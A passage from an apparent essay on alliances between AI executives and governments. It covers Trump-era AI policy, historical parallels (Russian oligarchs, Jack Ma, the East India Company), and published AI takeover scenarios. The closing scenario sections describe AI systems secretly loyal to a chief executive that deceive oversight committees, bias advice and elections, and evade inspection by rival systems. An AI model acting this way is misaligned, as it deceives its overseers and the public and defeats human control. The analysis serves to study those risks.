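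The industry had some success with Trump on regulation before the accord. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that officials considered reviewing advanced models before release. Basu reports that Trump weakened the plan for a 90-day review after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in AI and could let China catch up.

This is better evidence of influence than the donations, because Trump changed a particular policy after particular people objected. It does not prove that the money bought the change. Sacks had argued since the administration began that regulation would slow American companies in their race with China, and Trump publicly agreed.

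By June 5, 2026, the White House was also exploring a public stake in AI companies, and Trump was planning to meet their executives, according to Datoc (2026), in *Trump to meet with AI executives as he explores public stake*. The idea resembles the half share of TikTok that Trump proposed at the Stargate announcement.

A public stake could consist of non-voting shares, which would give taxpayers part of the profits, or of voting shares or a board seat, which would give the president's officials some say in how a company is run. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make 1 percent of the company worth about $14 billion. A government that owned such a stake would lose money whenever it imposed a safety rule that was costly to the company.

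None of the accord's four layers gives the government an ownership stake. A deal for one would look like an alliance if an AI company offered shares in return for faster permits or relief from regulation, but more like coercion if Trump demanded the shares and threatened to withhold licences.

### Whether the two sides now depend on each other

Basu (2026) argues in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* that Trump and the AI industry have tied their fortunes so closely that neither can disown a failure. He describes four bets they have made jointly.

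Both sides are betting that the trillions of dollars going into chips, power and data centres will pay off. Basu cites a forecast of $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure spending by 2032, and an analysis which found that the largest cloud companies have spent nearly $1 trillion more on AI since 2024 than it has brought in. Both sides are also counting on the companies to police themselves well enough that Washington does not have to step in after a disaster. They are betting that AI can become much more powerful without becoming much harder to control, and that Trump and the AI companies can work closely together without making each other more unpopular. Trump's approval was at record lows in September, and 74 percent of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll lacked trust in AI executives.

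Basu is persuasive about the economy. Investment in data centres has supported growth and the stock market, so a collapse would hurt Trump as well as the companies. But a crash in the country's fastest-growing industry would hurt any president, whatever his relationship with its leaders. Sharing this risk also doesn't commit Trump and the companies to each other, since both may be looking for ways to escape it.

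Several companies have prepared for Trump to have less influence in Washington. According to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026), industry leaders left the White House lunch bracing for a Democratic Congress. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman, as an individual, and Anthropic, as a company, therefore funded opposite sides of the argument over regulation, though both signed the accord. Brockman's position was also hedged, since Leading the Future supports both Democrats and Republicans.

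Amodei kept calling for a slowdown in AI development, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's wish to win the race. Altman said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". In a leaked prospectus for its own share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. American law punishes companies that mislead investors in such documents, so Anthropic had a stronger legal reason to be frank in its prospectus than in the accord.

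Basu reports that some AI company employees worry the partnership will lead people to hear any warning about catastrophic risk as an attack on Trump. An executive who depends on the president's goodwill might then hesitate to report that a model is dangerous. The accord could make this worse if Trump treats an incident as a broken promise to him.

Trump has also avoided committing to one position. In September he called fears of AI a hoax, then signed a document about those risks two weeks later and set up the Force within another week. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns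 against robust regulations* (2026).

His tone changed more than his policy did. In each of these statements after September, he accepted that AI carries some risk but still preferred to leave most of the work to the companies. But he promised nothing that would stop him from blaming them after a serious accident. He could say they had broken a morally binding agreement, and he could start with Ferguson's investigation.

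### What the midterms changed

Voters went to the polls five weeks after the lunch. Trump had said, when asked whether his support for data centres could hurt Republicans, that technology companies would work to make communities "happy" about the construction. Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned on pausing data centre permits, won the governor's race in Texas, the state with the most announced Stargate sites. Voters had many other reasons to choose her, so the result does not show what they think of AI. But OpenAI and Oracle will have to deal with a governor who has made promises about their business, and Trump cannot issue them state permits.

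The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so in early December the election had not yet changed who could pass a federal AI law or run a congressional committee. Trump's remarks on November 19 also suggest that the election had not changed his view of regulation.

An election result also cannot directly undo most of what Trump offers AI executives, because he does not need a vote in Congress to grant an export licence, award a contract, speed up a federal permit or drop an investigation. The accord never went to Congress. A hostile majority could still make the relationship less comfortable by summoning executives to testify, demanding their correspondence with the White House or refusing to fund the Force. It could also take up the frontier AI bills that members have proposed, although Trump could veto them.

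The time left in Trump's term may matter more to the companies than any single result. He leaves office in January 2029, and the executives expect to run their companies for longer than that. His favour becomes a little less valuable each month, while the goodwill of his possible successors becomes more valuable. Companies planning data centres with 20-year leases have to consider several future presidents.

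### One coalition or several

By itself, the accord is ordinary industry policy. Governments often let an industry regulate itself, and the commitments Biden obtained in 2023 were similar. All six companies accepted the same terms, so none gained an advantage over the others. Trump gained an answer to voters who worried about AI, but the accord did not help him do anything that courts or legislators could previously have stopped.

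The executives also share an interest in avoiding strict rules, and Trump has mostly given them what they want. But the companies need him for different things, and sometimes want him to act against one another, so it is hard to describe the president and the industry as a single coalition.

| Company | Signatory | Other dealings with the administration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman | Stargate; the Brockmans' gifts to MAGA Inc.; FTC investigation |
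| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Pentagon designation; FTC investigation; private dinner with Trump |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Pentagon contract; sponsor of a government AI website's launch |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Seat on the science council; sponsor of the same launch |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Election spending; DOGE; SpaceX's contracts |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Export licences for its chips; partner in Stargate |

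Nvidia profits when the others buy more chips, and its chief executive is only loosely an AI executive. Musk and Altman have been enemies for years. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court while OpenAI had a contract with it. If Trump punished Anthropic again, the other five might object to the precedent, but some of them would also win its customers. Microsoft and Amazon could decline to sign and still attend the lunch, which suggests that membership itself brought few benefits.

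The accord is one public agreement covering several relationships of different strength. Musk's relationship with Trump is the closest to an executive–state coalition, because Musk supplies money and rockets while Trump supplies contracts and authority. It also survived a public break in 2025. Brockman's donations and OpenAI's foreign data centres are weaker evidence of such a coalition. Anthropic's signature is hardly evidence of an alliance, because one of the officials overseeing the accord is also trying to keep the company out of military work.

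This arrangement suits Trump because each company deals with him separately, so he can replace one with another unless it has something the others lack. An industry that acted together could refuse him something, as six companies might have done by all rejecting the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause. The accord's regular meetings could slowly lead the companies to act together if they learn to agree on standards they will all defend. The Force's working group, led by Trump's director of national intelligence, will follow those discussions.

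## Earlier business leaders and their rulers: Russia, China and the East India Company

The American episodes are all less than two years old, which is too recent to show how long an executive keeps what a political leader has helped him gain, but some older cases can show this. In Russia, a group of bankers acquired state companies while helping a president win re-election, and the next president put one of them in prison. In China, the government humbled the country's best-known technology founder and later welcomed him back. The East India Company ruled much of India with its own army, and the British Parliament took 85 years to remove it from government. In all three cases, the outcome depended in large part on who commanded the soldiers, ran the courts and collected the revenue.

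### Russia's loans for shares

In the autumn of 1995, Boris Yeltsin's government was short of money. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from selling state property that year but had raised only about $36 million by September, partly because parliament had banned the sale of shares in oil companies. Many people also expected Yeltsin to lose the June 1996 election to the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed a way round parliament's ban (Treisman 2010, *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*).

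Under Potanin's plan, the government would borrow money and pledge its shares as collateral. Businessmen would bid for the right to make each loan, and the winner would manage the pledged shares until the government repaid him. If it had not repaid him by September 1996, he could auction the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit. The government never repaid the loans, and most of the lenders sold the shares to themselves.

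Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who ran the bank Menatep, acquired the oil company Yukos this way. The loan was $159 million, against 45 percent of the company. After the second auction, the state had received a total of $159.8 million for a stake worth about $290 million on the stock market in October 1995. Three rival banks complained that the Yukos auction was rigged, according to The Moscow Times' *Auctions End on Contentious Note*. Another oil company, Surgutneftegaz, held its auction in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won.

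Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but thinks the giveaway was smaller than its reputation suggests. The government pledged shares in only 12 companies, worth less than a tenth of a very small stock market. It lost more on sales to Soviet-era managers of shares in the firms they already ran than on sales to the new bankers. Governments elsewhere typically sold state companies at about a third below market value, so the 45 percent discount on Yukos was high but not extraordinary. The buyers also took a real risk. The investor George Soros reportedly said one of the stakes was worthless because the Communists would win and cancel the auctions.

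That risk was useful to Yeltsin because the lenders could take full ownership only after the election, which gave them a strong reason to make sure he won. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), Anatoly Chubais, who ran the privatisation programme, defended the sales by saying that the Communists would have won in 1996 without them.

Treisman is less sure that Yeltsin needed to pay for this support, since rich men had plenty of other reasons to fear the Communists. Vladimir Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions but still used his television network, NTV, to support the campaign. The journalist David Hoffman found that the tycoons may have made a profit on the election, because the government let them buy its bonds cheaply. If so, the state indirectly paid for part of their help.

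This was an executive–state coalition, though it did not involve AI. Yeltsin kept the presidency, and the bankers gained companies they could not lawfully have bought in an ordinary sale. After the election, Potanin spent about six months as deputy prime minister. Boris Berezovsky, who had won a stake in the oil company Sibneft, got a post on the Security Council.

The bankers were still much weaker than they wanted people to think. Berezovsky claimed that he and six others controlled half the Russian economy, but Treisman calculates that their main industrial companies had revenues equal to about 6 percent of national output. They also lost most of their fights with the government after 1996. In 1997 the government sold a telecommunications stake to Potanin in what Treisman considers an honest auction, and Berezovsky and Gusinsky used their media to attack the officials responsible. Yeltsin's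 government was poor, but it controlled the army, the police and the prosecutors.

### Putin's new terms

Vladimir Putin became acting president on the last day of 1999. Berezovsky's television channel had supported his rise, but Putin owed the bankers much less than Yeltsin had. Elena Dikun reports in *The Kremlin Changes the Oligarchs' Diapers* that a deputy prosecutor general wrote to Potanin in July 2000 about his bank's dealings in 1995. Prosecutors threatened to reverse the sale of Norilsk Nickel, the mining company Potanin had acquired through loans for shares. The rigged auctions that made the bankers rich had also given any later government a legal excuse to take the companies back.

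Alarmed businessmen asked to see Putin, according to Lambroschini (2000), and on July 28 he received 21 of them at the Kremlin. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Again Rules Out Any "Redistribution of Property"* reports that he said afterwards he would not overturn the privatisations. The meeting was closed, so the rest of the bargain is known only from later reports. In the usual version, given by Newsday, the tycoons could keep their wealth if they stayed out of politics.

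Gusinsky and Berezovsky, who owned the most influential television channels, were reportedly not invited. Both had left Russia by the end of the year, and companies close to the Kremlin took over their channels.

Khodorkovsky stayed in Russia and remained involved in politics. He funded opposition parties and, in a televised meeting in February 2003, complained to Putin about corruption among officials. He was also discussing the sale of a large part of Yukos to an American oil company. Armed agents arrested him that October at an airport in Siberia. A Moscow court convicted him of fraud and tax evasion in 2005, and he spent ten years in custody before Putin pardoned him. The tax authorities sent Yukos enormous tax bills, and the government auctioned Yukos's main production unit to an unknown company, which the state oil firm Rosneft bought within days.

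In the Los Angeles Times article *Russian Government Will Not Take Over Economy, Putin Says*, Vyacheslav Nikonov, who headed a Moscow think tank, said the president's first message to the tycoons had been "Politics is for me." But Khodorkovsky's politics may not fully explain his fall. The market value of Yukos rose more than fiftyfold between the end of 1996 and the end of 2003. Treisman thinks the success of the bankers' companies attracted Putin's associates from the security services. A tycoon could therefore lose his company because he had defied the president, because someone near the president wanted it, or for both reasons.

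Khodorkovsky had controlled Yukos for about eight years. Other winners did much better. Roman Abramovich, Berezovsky's partner in Sibneft, sold the company to the state gas firm Gazprom for $13 billion in 2005, and Potanin still controlled Norilsk Nickel two decades after Putin's warning. They kept their wealth but had little independent power, because the president could reopen the question of how they got it. Russian courts offered no protection. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay the former majority shareholders of Yukos about $50 billion, but Russia has refused to pay.

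### Jack Ma and the halted share sale

Jack Ma never had the political leverage of Russia's bankers, because China's Communist Party faces no competitive elections that he could help it win. He co-founded Alibaba, the country's largest online retailer, and controlled Ant Group, whose Alipay app had about a billion users. These companies gave the party economic growth and the prestige of a world-class technology industry. In return, officials let them expand for years under light regulation.

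On October 24, 2020, Ma gave a speech in Shanghai to an audience that included senior financial officials. He said Chinese banks behaved like pawnshops and that regulators were stifling innovation. Ant was about to sell more than $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share sale in history. On November 2, regulators summoned Ma and two of Ant's executives. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had made the decision personally.

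Chinese regulators had a legitimate financial reason to intervene. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion) of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of the lending on its own books. Banks and investors supplied the rest and would take most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. Draft rules published on November 2 would have required online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of each loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant would have become less like a technology company that collected fees and more like a bank, which would have made it much less valuable.

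But regulators had known how Ant worked when they approved the share sale in October. The speech best explains why they stopped the sale ten days later, and the loans help explain why they kept up the pressure for years. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for preventing merchants from selling on rival sites. Alibaba eventually lost more than two-thirds of its peak market value. Ma, who had given speeches all over the world, largely disappeared from public life. In January 2023 he gave up control of Ant, keeping about 6 percent of the votes.

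Ma had no way to resist, because the party commands the army and supervises the courts. No Chinese judge would have ordered the stock exchange to let the sale go ahead. Ma kept a very large fortune, but Xi took away his control of a financial company and his public voice, which mattered more to the party than his money.

### Founders back in favour

The campaign against Ma grew into a wider crackdown on technology and private education companies, which damaged business confidence. By early 2025 Xi had reasons to restore that confidence. The economy was weak, and the government hoped to build on a rally in Chinese shares set off by the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, according to China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise*.

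On February 17, 2025, Xi met entrepreneurs in Beijing, the first such high-level meeting since 2018, as Yicai reported in *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025). The guests included Ma, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, and the heads of the phone and chip maker Huawei, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. Six entrepreneurs addressed Xi, as Geopolitechs notes in *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*, but Ma was not one of them. Xi then told them that the party's basic policies on private business "cannot and will not be changed", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025).

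They had reason to be sceptical, since the party had also said it supported private business before it stopped Ant's share sale. Still, the meeting showed that Xi needed them. A government that wants advanced chips, robots and AI models depends on people who know how to make them, and it can frighten them into investing less or moving abroad. But Xi depended on the industry as a whole, and could do without any particular founder.

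The party has several ways to influence the leading AI companies:

- Its constitution calls for a party branch in any firm with at least three members, which in practice includes every large AI company.
- Since August 2023, companies have needed to pass a security assessment before offering influential generative AI services to the public. The models must uphold "core socialist values".
- State bodies own 1 percent of important subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the largest AI developers. ByteDance's gives the government a seat on a three-person board.
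- Investment funds owned by Chinese cities hold shares in Zhipu, which develops large language models.

Chinese officials can also restrict travel and the sale of companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine the American company Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus, even though Manus's Chinese founders had already moved its headquarters to Singapore.

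Outsiders know little about how often officials use their board seats or what they ask for privately. Even so, the formal powers make it hard for a Chinese AI executive to be an independent partner, as Musk has been to Trump. A founder can become rich and influential by serving the party's goals, but the party can take his company even if no law clearly allows it. Even a founder who cooperates eagerly may have no safe way to refuse, so it is very hard to tell an alliance from coercion in China.

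### The East India Company's army and its friends in Parliament

Unlike the Russian bankers and Ma, the East India Company held many of the powers of a state. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and later kings granted it these powers. Sir Courtenay Ilbert's legal history, *The Government of India* (1916), records that in 1661 Charles II let the Company judge everyone living in its settlements and make war on non-Christian peoples. It gained the right to coin money in Bombay in 1677 and to raise troops in 1683, though the king reserved sovereignty over its forts.

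The Company's leader in these years, Sir Josiah Child, secured royal favour partly by persuading James II to buy a share in the business. This alliance with one king left the Company vulnerable when James lost his throne in the Revolution of 1688. Child's competitors then formed a rival company and took their case to Parliament, and he had to pay large bribes to get the charter renewed in 1693.

The East India Company became a territorial ruler in the mid-eighteenth century. Its army won battles at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company now collected the money and paid the soldiers, but it left criminal justice to the nawab, the local ruler, until 1772. That year it set up its own civil and criminal courts, which gave it control of most of the justice system.

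Much of the new wealth went to the Company's employees. A parliamentary committee counted nearly £6 million in payments from Indian princes and others in Bengal between 1757 and 1766, not including a separate grant to Robert Clive, who won the Battle of Plassey. Two to three hundred officials came home between the 1760s and the 1780s, and several bought large estates and entered Parliament, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (2019). In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned Company stock or were paid by the Company, according to Gautam Mukunda's column in The Star, *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, which compares the Company with today's AI developers.

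Anyone with £500 of Company stock could also vote in its general meeting, which could overrule the directors, so factions bought shares to win particular decisions. Parliament tried to stop this in 1767 by requiring voters to have held their stock for six months. In the same year it limited the Company's dividend and made the Company pay the Treasury £400,000 a year. The payments gave ministers their own interest in Indian revenue, just as a public stake in AI companies would give an American government an interest in AI profits.

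### How Parliament took control

The Company turned out to be nearly bankrupt. It was paying for an army of about 30,000 men and almost constant wars, while its shareholders voted themselves dividends of 12 percent or more. Ilbert says a famine in 1770 killed more than a third of Bengal's people. Mukunda puts the deaths at anywhere from one million to perhaps ten million, and notes that the Company raised taxes during the famine. In July 1772 the directors admitted they were £1,293,000 short of what they needed for the next three months, and soon asked the government for a loan.

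Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773 and attached conditions. The Regulating Act named a governor-general and a council of four to run Bengal, made the Company's directors send ministers copies of important letters from India, and banned officials from taking presents. It also let the Crown set up a supreme court in Calcutta and appoint its judges. The Company's friends in Parliament could not stop these measures, and both the loan and the act passed by enormous majorities. Members who owned stock in the failing Company may have preferred a rescue with conditions to none at all.

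The new court's authority soon proved limited because the governor-general's council commanded the troops. When the court's sheriff tried to enforce an order against a landowner at Cossijurah, the council sent a company of sepoys (Indian soldiers) to drive his men away. The judges believed the law was on their side, but ministers in London did not object to the council's action.

In 1782 the House of Commons called for the recall of the governor-general, Warren Hastings, but the Company's shareholders kept him in office against the wishes of their own directors. The next year the politician Charles James Fox proposed to hand the Company's powers to seven commissioners named by Parliament. His opponents said this would give his party every well-paid job in India, and George III helped defeat the bill in the House of Lords.

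William Pitt, the prime minister whose government replaced Fox's, gained similar control in 1784 by leaving most appointments to the Company's directors, whose families and friends continued to benefit. His India Act created a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other members of the king's Privy Council. The board could read all the Company's papers, rewrite its instructions to India and send secret orders that most of the directors never saw. The Crown could dismiss any of the Company's officials in India, and the shareholders could no longer overturn a decision the board had approved.

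This settlement lasted until 1858, which complicates Mukunda's description of the Company as a sovereign "answerable only to its shareholders". He says its army reached about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's own, and that its soldiers swore their oath to the Company, not the Crown. But the army grew to that size in the early nineteenth century, when government ministers could already direct the Company's wars.

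Parliament gradually removed the Company's other privileges. It ended the monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped the Company trading in 1833, leaving it to govern India in trust for the Crown. In 1853 Parliament replaced the directors' patronage with competitive examinations for the Indian civil service. After sepoys in the Company's army rebelled in 1857, *An Act for the better Government of India* transferred the Company's territory, revenue and armed forces to Queen Victoria in 1858. The Act also made the Company hand over its records, except those concerning shares and dividends.

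The East India Company ruled Bengal independently only from 1765 to 1773, or to 1784 at the latest, but its shareholders kept their income for nearly a century after that. In 1833 Parliament promised them a dividend of 10.5 percent a year, paid by Indian taxpayers, and they received it until the government bought them out in 1874.

### How far the comparison goes

The cases differ most in what the business side controlled.

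| Case | Force | Courts | Revenue | What became of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bankers, 1995–2003 | The state | The state | State taxes; oil and metal profits went to the bankers | Khodorkovsky lost Yukos after about eight years; others kept or sold their companies |
| Jack Ma, 2020–2025 | The party | The party | State taxes; Ant earned fees on loans | Ma lost control of Ant but kept his fortune |
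| East India Company, 1765–1773 | The Company | The nawab, then largely the Company | The Company | Parliament imposed conditions after eight years |
| East India Company, 1784–1858 | Company troops, under ministers' direction | Company and Crown courts | The Company, under ministers' direction | Political power shrank; dividends continued until 1874 |

The businessmen without soldiers lost quickly once the ruler turned against them. Agents arrested Khodorkovsky in a morning, and officials stopped Ant's share sale within ten days of Ma's speech. The East India Company was much harder to remove, but its army did not save it from Parliament, because the troops were months away by sea while its directors, shareholders and creditors lived in London under English law. An AI company with a powerful product may be similarly vulnerable if its owners, staff and data centres are all within reach of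 one government.

Potanin, Ma and the Company's shareholders all kept a good deal of wealth after they lost the ability to oppose the government. Someone who looks only at wealth could therefore mistake a dependent businessman for a powerful one.

These three cases cannot establish a general rule. They involve very different governments, and the British one has no single leader at its centre after 1688. They were also chosen because they ended differently, and many quieter arrangements in history might suggest another conclusion. Treisman mentions one from Mexico. In 1990 President Carlos Salinas sold the national telephone company, Telmex, to a group led by his friend Carlos Slim for $1.76 billion, in an auction that the loser said was rigged. Salinas and Slim deny any impropriety. Slim still dominated Mexican telephones in 2009, fifteen years after Salinas left office, and Telmex was worth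 about $19 billion.

A more basic difference from AI is that Yeltsin, Xi and the Company all relied on large numbers of people to fight, judge and collect taxes. The Company lost India after its own sepoys turned on it. After the Crown took over, many of the Company's European soldiers protested in 1859 that Parliament had transferred them to the queen without asking them, and about 10,000 chose to go home. A government that took over a company's AI systems would face no such protest if the systems obeyed whoever held the passwords, though the company might have built in a secret loyalty to itself.

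## Scenarios in which an executive gains control through government

In the American episodes, AI was mostly a product that executives sold to officials. Researchers worry more about later systems that could run companies, ministries and armies with little human help. Nobody has yet seen an executive and a president share control of such a system, so some researchers have written scenarios of how that might happen.

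Three of these scenarios put company leaders and officials on a joint committee. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) changes the assumptions of *AI 2027* so that a chief executive ends up ruling. The third is the short fictional scenario in 80,000 Hours' introduction to power concentration.

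The stories are useful for finding the points at which a plan depends on somebody's mistake. They are not evidence that the events they describe will happen, and each extra detail makes a story less likely to come true as written. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis is valuable even if it is unlikely.

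### The committee in *AI 2027*

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the world in AI in 2027, with a Chinese competitor two months behind. In October a whistleblower reveals that its newest model may be working against its makers. The White House, which already fears the company is becoming too powerful, considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest. Instead it expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government staff.

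The story has two endings, which depend on whether the committee votes to keep using the suspect model. In one, it votes 6–4 to continue, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it votes 6–4 against, and researchers build a safer successor.

OpenBrain loses much of its lead over China because of the pause, so the president negotiates with the heads of the other leading American AI companies. They let him close their most advanced projects under the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. They accept nominal payments for their computing power and do not sue. In return they join the merged project, which holds half of the world's AI computing power, compared with the fifth that OpenBrain held alone.

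The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave. Members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, so nobody can secretly ask a superhuman model for help against the others.

In this scenario, the president gets control of the best AI without a court battle, and the executives get a share in something much more powerful than the companies they gave up. Some members of the partnership still dream of taking over. An executive would tell himself that he had to act first because the president might soon make the AI personally loyal, while the president would tell himself that nobody had voted for the chief executive.

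The public knows much less than the committee does. In May 2028 the government releases a smaller version of its superhuman AI, with undisclosed instructions to make people feel better about AI. During that year's election campaign, the vice president describes the committee to voters as a group of security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to control the AI, but he says Congress would be too slow.

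The committee includes several of the president's allies and few supporters of the opposition candidate. It still gives both campaigns equal help from the AI, partly on principle and partly because a disgruntled member might go to the press. The vice president wins easily. Neither side cheats, but voters don't know how much power the committee holds.

According to an appendix, this arrangement cannot last. Either the committee gives up its power to Congress and the public, or it uses the AI to end democracy. The appendix treats both outcomes as plausible. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* is more pessimistic and describes the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

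*AI 2027* does not recommend the slowdown ending either. According to its web edition, the ending that seemed most plausible, in which the AI wins, was written first. The slowdown ending was a later attempt to find the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. It depends on luck and on "virtuous people winning power struggles".

### How Kastner's chief executive comes to rule

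Alex Kastner, a contributor to the AI Futures Project, uses the same company and much the same committee in his scenario. The main difference is that OpenBrain's AI is secretly loyal to the chief executive before the government steps in. After that, the chief executive gains power mostly through politics.

The chief executive's motives are partly defensive. He thinks officials do not understand what is coming, and fears that they will panic and nationalise his company, regulate it out of existence or misuse AI for political ends. Kastner mentions the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance when the government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose nuclear proliferation. But the chief executive also likes being in control. He delays oversight for a while by warning that it would slow progress and help China.

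The president then signs an order creating the committee, which reports to him. The chief executive becomes one voter among several and loses his special access to the company's systems. This gives the government formal control, but the members take advice from an AI that works for the chief executive. When a few of them consider seizing more power, the AI exaggerates the risks and they give up the idea. The committee therefore restrains its other members but not the chief executive, who most needed restraining.

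In early 2028, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American competitors, but their AI systems limit what OpenBrain's AI can do without being exposed. The committee, under the AI's influence, then lobbies the government to merge all American AI computing power into one project to stay ahead of China. The president does so under the Defense Production Act, and the government presents the result as something like an equal partnership.

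The heads of the other companies distrust OpenBrain's chief executive and demand that their own AI systems inspect his. The government agrees, but their systems are weaker than his and find nothing. Officials attribute the remaining complaints to envy. The rivals do feel some envy, and although they are the people best placed to suspect him, they also have the most obvious reason to invent a charge.

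Over the rest of 2028, OpenBrain's AI spreads through the economy, the civil service and the armed forces. Ambitious people rely on it for speeches and strategy, and it gives slightly better help to the chief executive and his allies. It also favours him on social media. A politician with close ties to him wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser. Kastner compares the post to those held by the investor Peter Thiel in Trump's first administration and Musk at the start of the second.

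The adviser gradually replaces the president's other advisers with people loyal to himself. Kastner likens him to a shogun, one of the military rulers who governed Japan in the emperor's name. Chinese diplomats first settle the division of Earth and space with him, before Xi Jinping and the American president hold a ceremony. Congress passes a disastrous law but backs down when he urges it to.

The executive could use hidden weaknesses in the army's weapons to stage a coup, but he doesn't need to. Kastner told readers that an earlier draft ended in a military coup. He dropped that ending after deciding that an AI able to overpower the army could probably also manage something subtler.

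The comparison with Musk holds only for the beginning of the adviser's career. Trump could tell his cabinet that they, not Musk, would decide whom to dismiss, and the cabinet still consisted of his own people. The president in Kastner's scenario presumably keeps the legal right to dismiss his adviser, but to use it he would need staff the adviser did not choose and an AI that did not warn the adviser first.

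Neither president in the story gets a fair exchange. The first believes the committee has given him control of the AI, when it has given him almost nothing. The second may owe his election partly to the AI's help, so he and the adviser could begin as partners, but he ends up with a title and no power. Both are what Kastner calls human "pawns", people a dictator uses who know little of the plan. In a note on whether a lone plotter or a small group is the greater danger, Kastner writes that many modern dictatorships look like one person's work, even where the dictator used such pawns.

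### The council in the 80,000 Hours scenario

Hadshar's scenario for 80,000 Hours is shorter, and she calls it very stylised. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The American government fears that China will use its industrial strength to overtake the United States, so it places all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and executives.

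Apex gets only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and the council makes the main decisions about military AI, infrastructure and the redistribution of income. Apex then wants to merge with Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60 percent of the computing power used for AI in the United States.

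The president proposes to block the merger. Economic models produced for the council predict that if he does, China will overtake America and the economy will collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The models run on Apex's technology and subtly favour its interests in ways that less advanced AI cannot detect. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger are told that it is good for the country, but most of those advisers also come from Apex or Paradox.

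By 2035 the two companies' systems draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate the options. The executives could seize the council openly but have no reason to. Hadshar does not say whether they ordered the systems' bias at the outset or only benefited from it. Either way, this is capture, because the companies steer the body that is supposed to direct them. The executives need only a minority of seats because the other six members depend on the companies for their facts.

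| Story | Who knows what | Who is deceived | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Committee members can read one another's conversations with the AI | The public, about the committee's power | Partnership |
| Kastner | Only the chief executive knows of the AI's loyalty to him | Both presidents, the committee, competitors and the public | Deception |
| 80,000 Hours | Apex supplies most of what other council members learn | The president, other members and the public | Capture, helped by deception |

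The three arrangements would look much alike from outside. In each, the public would know that officials and executives sat together on a committee and that the government was worried about China. Outsiders could tell more about who was in charge if they knew whether officials had advice from an AI that the company did not build, and whether anyone could read the executives' conversations with their own AI. The number of committee seats on each side would reveal little about this.

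### Whether one company could get far enough ahead

The AI Futures Project says Kastner's story assumes, among other things, that one company and one country have a commanding lead. If several teams stay close together, it says, a single group will find it harder to act against the government and the public. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models of roughly similar strength, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. No American company can yet present itself to a president as the only one that matters. The Pentagon, for example, signed with OpenAI within hours of its break with Anthropic.

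This is less reassuring than it sounds. In *AI 2027*, AI systems do the research themselves and make years of progress in weeks. If that happened, a three-month lead could be enormous, and companies that are level today might not stay level. Outsiders also would not see models that a company kept to itself.

The government can also create a dominant project when no company is dominant, so competition among companies protects the public only while the government wants several companies to exist. Apex's competitors are close behind it when Washington puts all AI work under the council, and OpenBrain's advantage over China is shrinking when the president orders the slowdown merger.

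*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president may be able to use the Defense Production Act to force the creation of such a project, but notes that experts disagree about how likely this is. The practical obstacles in late 2026 are larger than in the stories. Musk and Altman would have to work together. Much of the computing power OpenAI uses belongs to Oracle, SoftBank and others, who have borrowed or invested billions relying on long leases and would be unlikely to accept token payments.

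### Whether the AI would do as its owner wanted

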